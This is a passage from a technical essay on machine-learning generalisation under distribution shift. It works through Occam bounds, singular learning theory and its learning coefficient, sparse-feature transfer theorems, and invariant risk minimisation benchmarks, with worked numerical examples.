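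$$\epsilon_S \lesssim \frac{\ln(1/P(S))}{m}$$

The bound has no square root because the training error is zero. If random weights fit 1,000 cat and dog photographs with probability $10^{-30}$, the source error is at most about 7%. For random labels, $P(S)$ averages $2^{-1000}$, because the probability is split among $2^{1000}$ labellings, and the bound rises to a useless 69%. So even a very small chance that random weights fit the data can give a good guarantee, as long as it is far larger than it would be without any preference among labellings.

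This bound treats training as if it drew random networks until one fitted the data. Real training adjusts the weights step by step, but in the Boolean experiments it found functions of each complexity about as often as random drawing would. That suggests the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the network's architecture.

The evidence is weaker for larger problems. With 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, wider starting distributions again led to higher test error, but Mingard and colleagues could not calculate all the probabilities. All these networks were plain fully connected classifiers. Mingard and colleagues also write that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably depends on inductive biases well beyond simplicity.

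### Is generalisation still a mystery?

Wilson thinks researchers have made too much of the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that nobody had found a formal measure by which large networks are simple, and they repeated this in a 2021 version of their paper. Wilson replies that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds had provided such a measure for decades. He thinks it was a mistake to assume that avoiding overfitting requires a small hypothesis class. A large class works just as well, he argues, if the learner prefers its simple members, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias.

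His main example uses a polynomial rather than a neural network. The polynomial contains powers of $x$ up to 15, and he penalises the coefficients of high powers more heavily than those of low powers. If the data lie on a straight line, many such polynomials pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can use its high powers to fit them. This polynomial did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15, for every amount of data and every target function he tried. A version with powers up to 150 could fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data reasonably well, as the image networks do.

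He also cites a 2022 result that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%. This is strong evidence that a large network can fit images with a function whose description is short enough to guarantee good performance.

Compression may not explain why ordinary networks generalise. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) point out that the tightest bounds for image models come from networks whose developers heavily altered the training to make them compressible. A guarantee for such a network shows that a simple solution exists, but ordinary training may find a different one. Wilson writes that recent bounds become tighter as models get larger, but the bounds for quantised GPT-2 and LLaMA2 became looser with size.

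A more serious objection is that a bound measures simplicity after training and doesn't explain where it came from. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up a growing share of the possible weight settings as networks get larger. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. But he says it is an open question why the preference for simple solutions is stronger in larger models. He also lists ways in which neural networks remain distinctive, including their ability to learn useful features and the success of one architecture on so many kinds of data. These matter more for success on new distributions than the phenomena he considers solved.

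### What simplicity can do on a new distribution

None of these bounds covers a changed distribution. Lotfi and colleagues leave generalisation beyond the training distribution to future work. We can bound error on the new distribution by dividing an Occam bound on source error by the weight ratio, but then simplicity helps only by keeping source error low. Developers can already measure source error with held-out data.

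A preference for simple rules can explain more if we make assumptions about the true rule. Suppose that source and target share a labelling rule $f^*$ that can be described in $k$ bits, that the labels contain no errors, and that the learner outputs the shortest rule that fits every training example. Since $f^*$ fits them all, the learner's rule has at most $k$ bits. Also assume that every rule of at most $k$ bits with a target error of at least $\epsilon$ has a source error of at least $\gamma$.

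Any one of these bad rules fits all $m$ training examples with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^m \le e^{-\gamma m}$. There are at most $2^k$ of them, so the chance that even one survives is at most $2^k e^{-\gamma m}$. This is below $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma}$$

and the learner's target error is then below $\epsilon$. With $k = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 2,400 examples are enough.

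The guarantee can hold even when the weight ratio is zero, because the ratio depends on every set of inputs, whereas this condition depends only on the mistakes that short rules make. A target may consist entirely of photographs that the source could never produce, and the guarantee still holds if no short rule is nearly right on the source and wrong on the target. Low source error also matters, because any rule of at most $k$ bits with a source error below $\gamma$ must have a target error below $\epsilon$. Scale and simplicity would then work together, since more training would lower source error and simplicity would limit how the remaining functions could behave elsewhere.

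Besides being simple and shared, the true rule has to be simpler than the alternatives. In the red-pixel example, the rule $x$ is shorter than $x \oplus y$, so a preference for short rules gives the answer most people would want. If the users had wanted $x \oplus y$, the same preference would lead to the wrong rule. Likewise, if most dogs in a collection are on grass and most cats are indoors, "mostly green means dog" is shorter than any description of a dog.

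*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that real problems such as recognising objects took evolution millions of years to solve, so a very simple solution probably relies on a superficial feature and will fail on somewhat different data. It recommends using a small network to detect such shortcuts, then steering the larger network away from them. A learner that avoided very simple solutions in this way would have the opposite preference to the one the Occam bound supports.

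A varied source reduces this danger. If 1% of the photographs show dogs indoors, the grass rule has a source error of at least 1%, and enough training will rule it out. But a language model takes gigabytes to store, and far too many rules can be described in that much space for anyone to check that they all satisfy the condition. Aaronson and colleagues prove a more specific theorem, in which a rule is simple if it depends on few features of the input.

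Another approach is to use labelled examples from the new task. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two questions have the same meaning, changing the weights through only 30,000 adjustable numbers. They could guarantee an error of at most 35.3% when starting from pretrained weights, but only 71.7%, worse than a coin toss, when starting from random ones. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4% respectively. The pretrained weights evidently already contained much of what both tasks required, so good solutions were easier to describe as changes to those weights. The guarantee still comes from the labelled examples, so it doesn't explain how a model can succeed on a new distribution without them.

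Some evidence suggests that large models prefer simple patterns even in unfamiliar data. Lotfi and colleagues cite work in which language models favoured simple number sequences that they had not trained on, and did so even before any training. Wilson adds that a model trained only to continue text can forecast time series about as well as some models built for the purpose. Both findings fit the idea that a general preference for simple patterns carries over to new kinds of data, but internet text contains many tables and number sequences, so this kind of data may not have been new to the trained models.

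## What does singular learning theory add?

The Occam bound measures a network's simplicity by how few bits can describe it. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures it by how precisely the weights have to be set. This measure, the learning coefficient, depends on the data as well as the model, so it avoids a basic fault of VC dimension. But the theory's main formulas concern error on the source distribution, and much less of the theory deals with a target distribution that differs from the source.

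### Many weight settings, one function

Suppose a small network predicts $abx$ from an input $x$, where $a$ and $b$ are its two weights. Halving $a$ and doubling $b$ does not change its predictions. If $a = 0$, the prediction is 0 whatever the value of $b$. Although the network has two weights, it can only represent lines through the origin.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) calls a model regular if a single setting of the weights gives the lowest loss and the loss curves upwards in every direction from it. Otherwise the model is singular. Classical statistics mostly assumes the regular case, in which the number of weights determines how fast error falls with more data. Neural networks are singular, and counting their weights overstates their complexity.

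### The learning coefficient

Let $K(w)$ be the amount by which the loss at setting $w$ exceeds the minimum. Draw the weights at random from some starting distribution (the prior), and let $\text{Vol}(\epsilon)$ be the probability that $K(w)$ is below $\epsilon$. Watanabe proves that for small $\epsilon$ this probability behaves like

$$\text{Vol}(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{M-1}$$

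The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is unrelated to the joint error, which is also written $\lambda$. $M$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. A small $\lambda$ means that the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks slowly as we lower the loss threshold.

Four small cases show how this works, with every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| $K(w)$ | Probability that $K < 10^{-4}$ | Probability that $K < 10^{-8}$ | $\lambda$ |
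|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 |
| $a^2 + b^2$ | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 |

The weight must lie within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of zero for $w^2$, but only within $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for $w^4$. The last two rows each have two weights. Both must be small in the third row, but only one needs to be small in the fourth. The fourth row therefore has $M = 2$, so its probabilities fall a little more slowly than those for $w^2$, even though $\lambda$ is the same.

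A regular model with $W$ weights has $\lambda = W/2$ if the prior doesn't vanish at the best setting. Singular models can have a much smaller $\lambda$. To find it, Watanabe uses a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees a change of variables that turns $K$ into a product of even powers near each minimum, $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots$. The change of variables also scales volumes by a factor proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}u_2^{h_2}\cdots|$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $M$ is the number of variables that tie for it. For $w^4$ no change of variables is needed, so $k = 2$, $h = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/4$.

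### What the coefficient predicts

Watanabe's formulas describe a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. Each setting counts in proportion to its posterior probability. To get the posterior, the learner multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gives to the training data, then rescales the results.

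The free energy $F_m$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prior-weighted average gives to all $m$ training examples together. The generalisation loss $G_m$ is the learner's expected loss on a fresh example from the source. With $L_0$ for the lowest loss any setting reaches, their averages over training sets are

$$\mathbb{E}[F_m] = mL_0 + \lambda\ln m - (M-1)\ln\ln m + \text{constant} + \dots$$

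$$\mathbb{E}[G_m] = L_0 + \frac{\lambda}{m} + \dots$$

where the dots stand for terms that become negligible as $m$ grows.

The $\lambda\ln m$ comes from the volume formula. With $m$ examples, a setting whose loss is within about $1/m$ of the minimum is hard to distinguish from the best one. Together, such settings have a prior probability of roughly $m^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\ln m$. The second formula follows from the first because the expected loss on the next example is how much that example raises the free energy, and $\lambda\ln(m+1) - \lambda\ln m$ is about $\lambda/m$.

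A regular model with 1,000 weights has $\lambda = 500$, so after 100,000 examples its loss is about 0.005 above the minimum. A singular model with the same number of weights and $\lambda = 50$ would be about 0.0005 above it, the same as a regular model with 100 weights.

The first formula also implies a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that changes with the amount of data. Suppose one region of weight settings has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The lower loss reduces the region's relative free energy by $0.01m$, while the higher learning coefficient increases it by $10\ln m$. The posterior therefore favours the simpler region until there are about 9,100 examples, then shifts to the more accurate one. Watanabe calls such a shift a phase transition.

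These results assume that the examples are independent, that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, that the variance of the loss meets a technical condition, and that all the best settings make the same predictions on the source. Analytic functions are infinitely smooth, so networks with ReLU units don't satisfy the second assumption. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) found that the formulas change when the best settings make different predictions on the source.

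### How the data enter

One example is a model that predicts $w^2x$ with a single weight $w$. If the true slope is 0, the excess loss is proportional to $(w^2)^2 = w^4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the true slope is 1, the excess loss is proportional to $(w^2-1)^2$, which is about $4(w-1)^2$ near $w = 1$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The hypothesis class is the same in both cases, but by Watanabe's formula the excess loss for the same number of examples is twice as large when the true slope is 1.

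The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also depends on the input distribution. If $x$ is always zero in the source data, the weight has no effect on the loss and $\lambda$ is 0. So, unlike VC dimension, $\lambda$ can differ between an easy dataset and a hard one. But nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing the true distribution.

### Are the favoured functions the right ones?

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, denies that any of this explains why networks generalise. His first objection is that the main theorems hold in the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already shows that any learner with finite VC dimension does well. The puzzle is why networks do well with little data. His second objection is that the theory leaves out how weight settings map to functions. A low learning coefficient means that many nearby settings work about equally well, but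 the theorems give no reason to expect those settings to compute a plausible function. Skalse does not share the common objection that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, because he thinks the two are similar enough in practice.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that represents polynomials up to $x^4$. The coefficient of each power is a product of separate weights, from one weight for the constant to five for $x^4$. Skalse argues that the model therefore favours $x^4$ over simpler curves through the same data point, since more directions in weight space leave $x^4$ unchanged. This seems wrong under Watanabe's rules. If the data determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ whether or not its true value is zero, so every polynomial in the class has $\lambda = 5/2$, and the multiplicity favours the constant over $x^4$.

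A learner's bias towards one function over another still depends on how the model is parameterised, and the one-weight model is enough to show this. If the slope is $1 - w^2$ instead of $w^2$, the model can still represent slopes of 0 and 1, but slope 1 now has the lower learning coefficient instead of slope 0. With $w$ drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, $w^2$ falls within 0.1 of 0 about three times as often as it falls within 0.1 of 1, and the reverse is true for $1 - w^2$.

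Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, accepted much of this in the discussion under Skalse's post. He distinguished how a model with too many weights *can* generalise from why neural networks in particular *do* so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about gradient descent. On the second, he wrote that the known results about networks are far from an answer, and that the theory only reduces the question to why networks have a low $L_0$, a low $\lambda$ and a low value of a related quantity, the singular fluctuation. He thought the theory's present value was in studying phase transitions and the structure that forms inside networks. The published summary of a talk by Hoogland (2025), *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, is less careful and states that the theory explains why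 networks generalise.

Other replies try to supply the missing link. One commenter imagines data that come from a network with three hidden units, and a learner with four. The spare unit can be switched off in many different ways, which lowers $\lambda$, so the data are easier to learn than data from a full four-unit network. Skalse answers that this helps only if the world resembles a small network, which is an assumption about the world. Another commenter considers the polynomial example unrepresentative, because its symmetries are the same everywhere in weight space. In a ReLU network, two neighbouring pieces of the function can line up into one straight piece. The hidden joint between them can then slide along it without changing the function, so the weights can vary more when the function is simpler. Skalse agrees that a low $\lambda$ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks.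 He adds that if we assume this, the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured explains generalisation without any algebraic geometry. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that studying this preference is itself learning theory for singular models. That seems right, but it is a point about what to call the explanation, and it leaves open whether Watanabe's formulas provide it.

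Almost all of this argument concerns new data from the source. Asked what he meant by generalisation, Skalse said mostly low test error.

### When the test distribution changes

Weights that can vary without changing the source loss lower $\lambda$, but they can raise the loss on another distribution. Suppose that $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, and that both true weights are 1. In the source data, $x_1$ is either 1 or −1 and $x_2$ is always 0, just as the corner pixel was always red. The second weight has no effect on the source loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. After 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner's excess loss on the source is about $1/20{,}000$.

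On the target, $x_2$ is also 1 or −1, and the labelling rule is the same. The learner has found out nothing about $w_2$. If its prior for that weight was standard normal, its excess loss on the target stays at about 0.35 however much source data it receives. The source coefficient is low partly because the source data do not constrain $w_2$.

Singular learning theory helps when the source and target overlap enough, because the earlier bound on excess loss then extends to the target. If no input is more than $B$ times as common on the target as on the source, and the model can represent the true rule, the average excess loss on the target is at most about $B\lambda/m$. With $B = 20$, $\lambda = 50$ and $m = 100{,}000$ examples, this bound is 0.01.

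Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues (2007) analysed distribution shift in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*. They derived an upper bound on the Bayesian error under very general conditions. Their main finding was that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the distribution stays the same, are important when it changes. They also proposed a modified stochastic complexity (another name for the free energy) for choosing a model to suit a particular shift.

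A variant of the two-weight example illustrates how a negligible quantity can become important. Let $x_2$ be non-zero in one in a million source examples. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of these. Not knowing $w_2$ then adds about 0.00000035 to the source error, less than 1% of the total, but 0.35 to the target error. A formula that keeps only the largest source term would omit the small contribution from $w_2$, so it would not reveal the increase in target error.

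Yamazaki and Watanabe followed this up with *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (2007). Their experiments agreed with the theory, but in some cases the type of basis function, the building block of the model's predictions, was also important. This is close to Skalse's point about how the model is written. Both papers long predate large pretrained models.

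### Measuring the response to a small shift

To apply this theory to a real network, researchers have to estimate $\lambda$ from samples. Watanabe's method raises the probability of the data to the power $1/\ln m$, which flattens the posterior so that it includes somewhat worse settings. The average training loss over this flattened posterior exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda\ln m/m$, so we can calculate $\lambda$ from the difference. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for deep networks that uses only the region around one trained setting. Researchers have to choose the size of that region, and the choice can matter because widening it may lower the coefficient but can never raise it (*Almost Bayesian*, 2025).

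More recent work asks how a network would respond if its training data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the research group Timaeus, define this response in *Structural Inference* and call it a susceptibility. They replace a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution with some other distribution, such as computer code, and pick a quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi$ changes as $\alpha$ rises from zero, divided by $m\beta$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the posterior concentrates on low loss. They prove that

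$$\chi = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\; L' - L\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on the original distribution and $L'$ the loss on the new one. Adding some of the new data takes probability away from weight settings that do badly on it. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ falls. The covariance involves only the original posterior, so nobody has to retrain the network. In practice Baker and colleagues sample settings near the trained weights by taking gradient steps with added noise.

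They tried this on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, trained on part of The Pile. (An attention head is a component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.) For each head, $\phi$ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights changed. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and calculated a susceptibility for every pair of head and token. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

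The same token could have a positive or negative value depending on its context, and the values were almost uncorrelated with the model's loss on each token, so they contain information that the loss doesn't. But a single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation across heads in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads within a layer responded to tokens in nearly the same pattern, differing mainly in strength and perhaps in sign. Baker and colleagues report that the responses still separate known types of head, including induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

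Two later papers, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) and *Patterning* (2026), use the smallest possible shift, a slight increase in the weight of one context and the token that follows it. The response to any larger mixture of these shifts is an average of the responses to the individual shifts.

A susceptibility describes how training on slightly different data would change the model, not how the existing model performs on different data. The two are more closely related when $\phi$ is the loss on some dataset, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026). Let $\phi$ be the target loss in the first two-weight example. The excess target loss, averaged over the posterior's weight settings, is 1. (The earlier figure was 0.35 because the learner averaged its predictions before computing the loss.) The susceptibility predicts that replacing one source example in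 100,000 with a target example would lower the averaged excess loss to 0.85, and the exact value is 0.87. A large response like this would show that the source data had left something important undetermined.

But the method needs data from the target and extrapolates only linearly. At one target example in 10,000, the same calculation predicts an impossible excess loss of −0.5, whereas the exact value is 0.375. Moving from web text to medical records is a much larger change than that. Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to find structure inside a network, and did not present them as predictions of target error.

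It is not yet known whether the underlying formulas describe models with billions of weights. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formulas become exact with enough data, but argues that with realistic amounts their errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of weights. In the discussion of Skalse's post, a defender of the theory called this an empirical question. He wrote that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small models with relatively little data, and that it was still unclear whether it would be useful for large language models.

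## Can reliance on a few stable features explain it?

In the two-weight example, the learner did badly on the target because the correct rule used an input that never varied in the source data. If neither the rule nor the learner had used that input, changing it would have done no harm. Several theories of transfer start from this observation. When a model and the correct rule both depend only on features that behave alike on source and target, everything else about the inputs can change without affecting the model's error. The mathematics is short and convincing, but there is much less evidence that large networks rely on such features, or that ordinary training leads them to.

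### Sparse rules

Suppose each photograph is a list of $n$ features. A hypothesis is $k$-sparse if its output depends on at most $k$ of them. We may know what kind of rule to expect, such as a straight-line boundary, without knowing which $k$ features it uses, so the hypothesis class must contain the rules of that kind for every choice of $k$ features.

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and that the labels contain no errors. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the class of allowed rules on one fixed set of $k$ features. Their theorem asks for

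$$m \ge C\,\frac{\text{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k) + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-sparse hypothesis $h$ that fits all of them has a source error of at most $\epsilon$. It also has a target error of at most $\epsilon$ on any target with the same joint distribution over $A$, the set of features that $h$ or $f$ uses. This set has at most $2k$ members, and the features outside it can change in any way.

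The proof first applies the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, with an allowance for not knowing which features matter. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose $k$ features from $n$, and the union of $M$ classes of VC dimension $d$ has VC dimension at most $4d + 10\ln M$. Allowing for every choice of features therefore adds at most $10k\ln n$ to the bound.

The second step carries the result over to the target. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree about a photograph depends only on $x_A$, the values of the features in $A$. Since $x_A$ has the same distribution on source and target, so does the disagreement:

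$$\epsilon_T(h) = \Pr_T[h(x_A) \ne f(x_A)] = \Pr_S[h(x_A) \ne f(x_A)] = \epsilon_S(h)$$

Suppose a straight-line boundary may use any 5 features out of a million. The VC dimension of such boundaries on a fixed set of 5 features is 6, and $5\ln 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 69. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and ignoring $C$, the formula gives about 57,000 examples. With only a thousand features to choose from, it gives about 31,000, so adding 999,000 irrelevant features less than doubles the number needed. Boundaries that may use all million features have a VC dimension of 1,000,001 and need about 760 million examples.

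VC dimension still appears in this theorem, but only to bound the error from learning the rule on the source. The guarantee of transfer comes entirely from the condition on the features. As before, developers can leave VC dimension out by measuring source error on held-out data.

The two distributions don't have to agree exactly on $A$. If the weight ratio is at least $r$ on every event that the features in $A$ determine, we replace $\epsilon$ with $r\epsilon$ in the formula, as before. Restricting the ratio to these events helps because the ordinary ratio can drop to zero because of a yellow corner pixel that neither rule uses.

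But it is not enough for the source and target to agree on the features the true rule uses, because the learned rule may use others, such as the corner pixel. It is also not enough for each feature to keep its own distribution, because the joint distribution can still change. Suppose the source and target are each half dogs and half cats. In the source, all the dogs are outdoors and all the cats are indoors, while in the target each animal is equally likely to be in either place. Each animal and each place is as common as before, but a rule that classifies by background falls from 100% accuracy to 50%.

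### Green and grue

Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem of generalising to a new distribution to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. A stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules conflict about emeralds first examined after that date.

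In terms of the theorem, the source contains only stones examined before the date and the target only later ones. Suppose the true rule identifies emeralds by their green colour. If the learner also outputs "green", then $A$ contains only colour, and the guarantee covers later stones as long as the mix of colours stays the same. If the learner outputs "grue", $A$ also contains the date of examination, which differs completely between source and target, so the guarantee no longer applies. A learner that prefers the rule with fewer features will choose "green".

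Goodman's reply to solutions of this kind uses a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. To somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" means grue before the date and bleen after it, so "green" is the rule that needs two features. Sparsity therefore depends on which features we start with. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume that the world reaches us through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. That seems fair for a colour and a date, but it's less clear what the distinguished features of a photograph or a paragraph would be.

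### Directions and noisy labels

No small set of pixels determines whether a photograph shows a dog. A rule might still depend on only a few combinations of pixels, and Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. A $k$-subspace junta is a function of the form

$$f(x) = g(Wx)$$

where $W$ has $k$ rows, each of which computes one weighted sum of all $n$ inputs. The first layer of a neural network computes weighted sums like these. The set $A$ now becomes the space spanned by the rows of both rules' matrices, and the source and target have to agree after projection onto that space. The same proof then works, since neither rule responds to movement in any other direction.

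This version needs far more data. Choosing 5 inputs from a million added 69 to the numerator, but choosing even one direction among a million inputs can raise the VC dimension to a million. The VC dimension can even be infinite when we know $g$ exactly. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1. Tilting its direction slightly can make a single wave give any labels to suitably spaced points. They avoid this by building $g$ from a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree, which covers ReLU networks. The resulting bound grows roughly in proportion to $kn$, so a small $k$ no longer explains how a model could learn from few examples, although it still limits what has to stay the same for the model to transfer.

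When no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee for the rule with the lowest training error becomes

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \frac{\text{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \epsilon$$

where opt is the lowest source error in the class, $\lambda$ is the joint error and $r$ is the weight ratio on $A$. The sample size now grows as $1/(r\epsilon)^2$. More data reduces only $\epsilon$. If opt is 1% and $\lambda$ is 3%, the first term is 4% when the distributions agree on $A$, 8% when $r$ is one half and 80% when $r$ is 0.05. For labels that nobody can predict well, such as the next word of a text, the bound is close to useless even with perfect agreement. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time on both distributions, it permits an error of 90%.

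### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on real data. Using the 2024 American Community Survey, they predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, training on 81,451 Californians and testing on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features intended for this task. The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an $L_1$ penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty lets the model use more columns. The accuracies below weight both income groups equally and are averaged over five random splits of the Californian data.

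| Columns used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rises from 102 to 702, accuracy barely changes in California, the source state, but drops by more than 9 points in Texas. Someone looking only at California accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the sparser model. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states.

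The number of columns can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Between the two weakest penalties tried, the model gained only about one column, yet accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it leaves in place, so a weaker penalty gives more weight to columns already in use, which may account for much of the loss. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. A linear model of census data is also very different from a pretrained network.

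### Relations that stay the same

Sparsity does not distinguish between two rules that each use one feature, such as one based on an animal's shape and one based on its background. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed choosing between such rules by stability. They imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network learns to classify by landscape and fails on a cow at the beach.

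The training data might have shown that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand in pastures in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass then varies between these "environments", while the link between cows and their shape does not. Standard practice pools and shuffles the pictures, which discards the record of which environment each came from.

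Their worked example predicts a number $Y$ from two others. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

$X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best coefficients for each environment.

| Predict $Y$ from | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
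|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is also by far the least accurate. In the first environment its expected squared error is 10, against 0.91 for the regression on both inputs. If the noise in $X_2$ has variance 100 on the target instead of 1, the regression on $X_1$ still has an error of 10, while the error of the regression on both inputs rises to 83. As in the two-feature example based on the work of Teney and colleagues, more source data would not help.

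Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features $\Phi(x)$ such that one and the same classifier on top of them is the best possible in every training environment. Searching for this directly is difficult, since each candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate optimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats $\Phi$ as the whole predictor and minimises

$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \gamma\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

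where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ rescales the predictor's output. If the output is already as good as rescaling can make it, moving $w$ slightly away from 1 doesn't change the error to first order, and the penalty is zero. If some environment would prefer a larger or smaller output, the penalty is positive.

Theorists soon found that invariant risk minimization can fail. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. Elsewhere it matches the solution that ordinary training would find, so it does no better than ordinary training on a target far from the training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss natural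 invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training on new environments.

### Invariance on a benchmark

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the most thorough early comparison of methods for generalising to new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or wildlife cameras at different sites. They held out one domain at a time, trained networks on the others with each of nine methods, and tested them on the held-out domain. Repeating everything three times with fresh random choices meant training 45,900 networks.

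Ordinary training on the pooled domains averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. The best of the nine methods reached 67.2%, and none beat ordinary training by more than a point, however the settings were chosen. In a later comparison on five of these collections, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM.

IRM's one clear success was on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in a way that changes between domains. IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the hidden domain. When they chose settings using the training domains, as a developer would have to, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Even setting the strength of IRM's penalty therefore requires some assumption about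 the target domain.

These results are evidence against IRM as a method, but much weaker evidence against stable features as an explanation, because ordinary training may already find such features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of ordinary training's strong performance to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each picture. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained on randomly recoloured pictures can't rely on colour, so a later change of colours affects it little. They also doubt whether some of the tests are reasonable, since there is no obvious reason why a network trained only on photographs should recognise cartoons.

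### Which data can identify the right features

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, asked what a learner needs in order to find stable features when it has a single source and a single target. It starts with a collection of feature maps, each of which reduces a photograph to some set of features. They assume that at least one map in the collection has three properties:

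- It keeps everything needed to label source photographs as well as possible, with a clear gap between the classes.
- It places every target photograph close to some source photograph.
- Source and target photographs that land close together have the same correct label.

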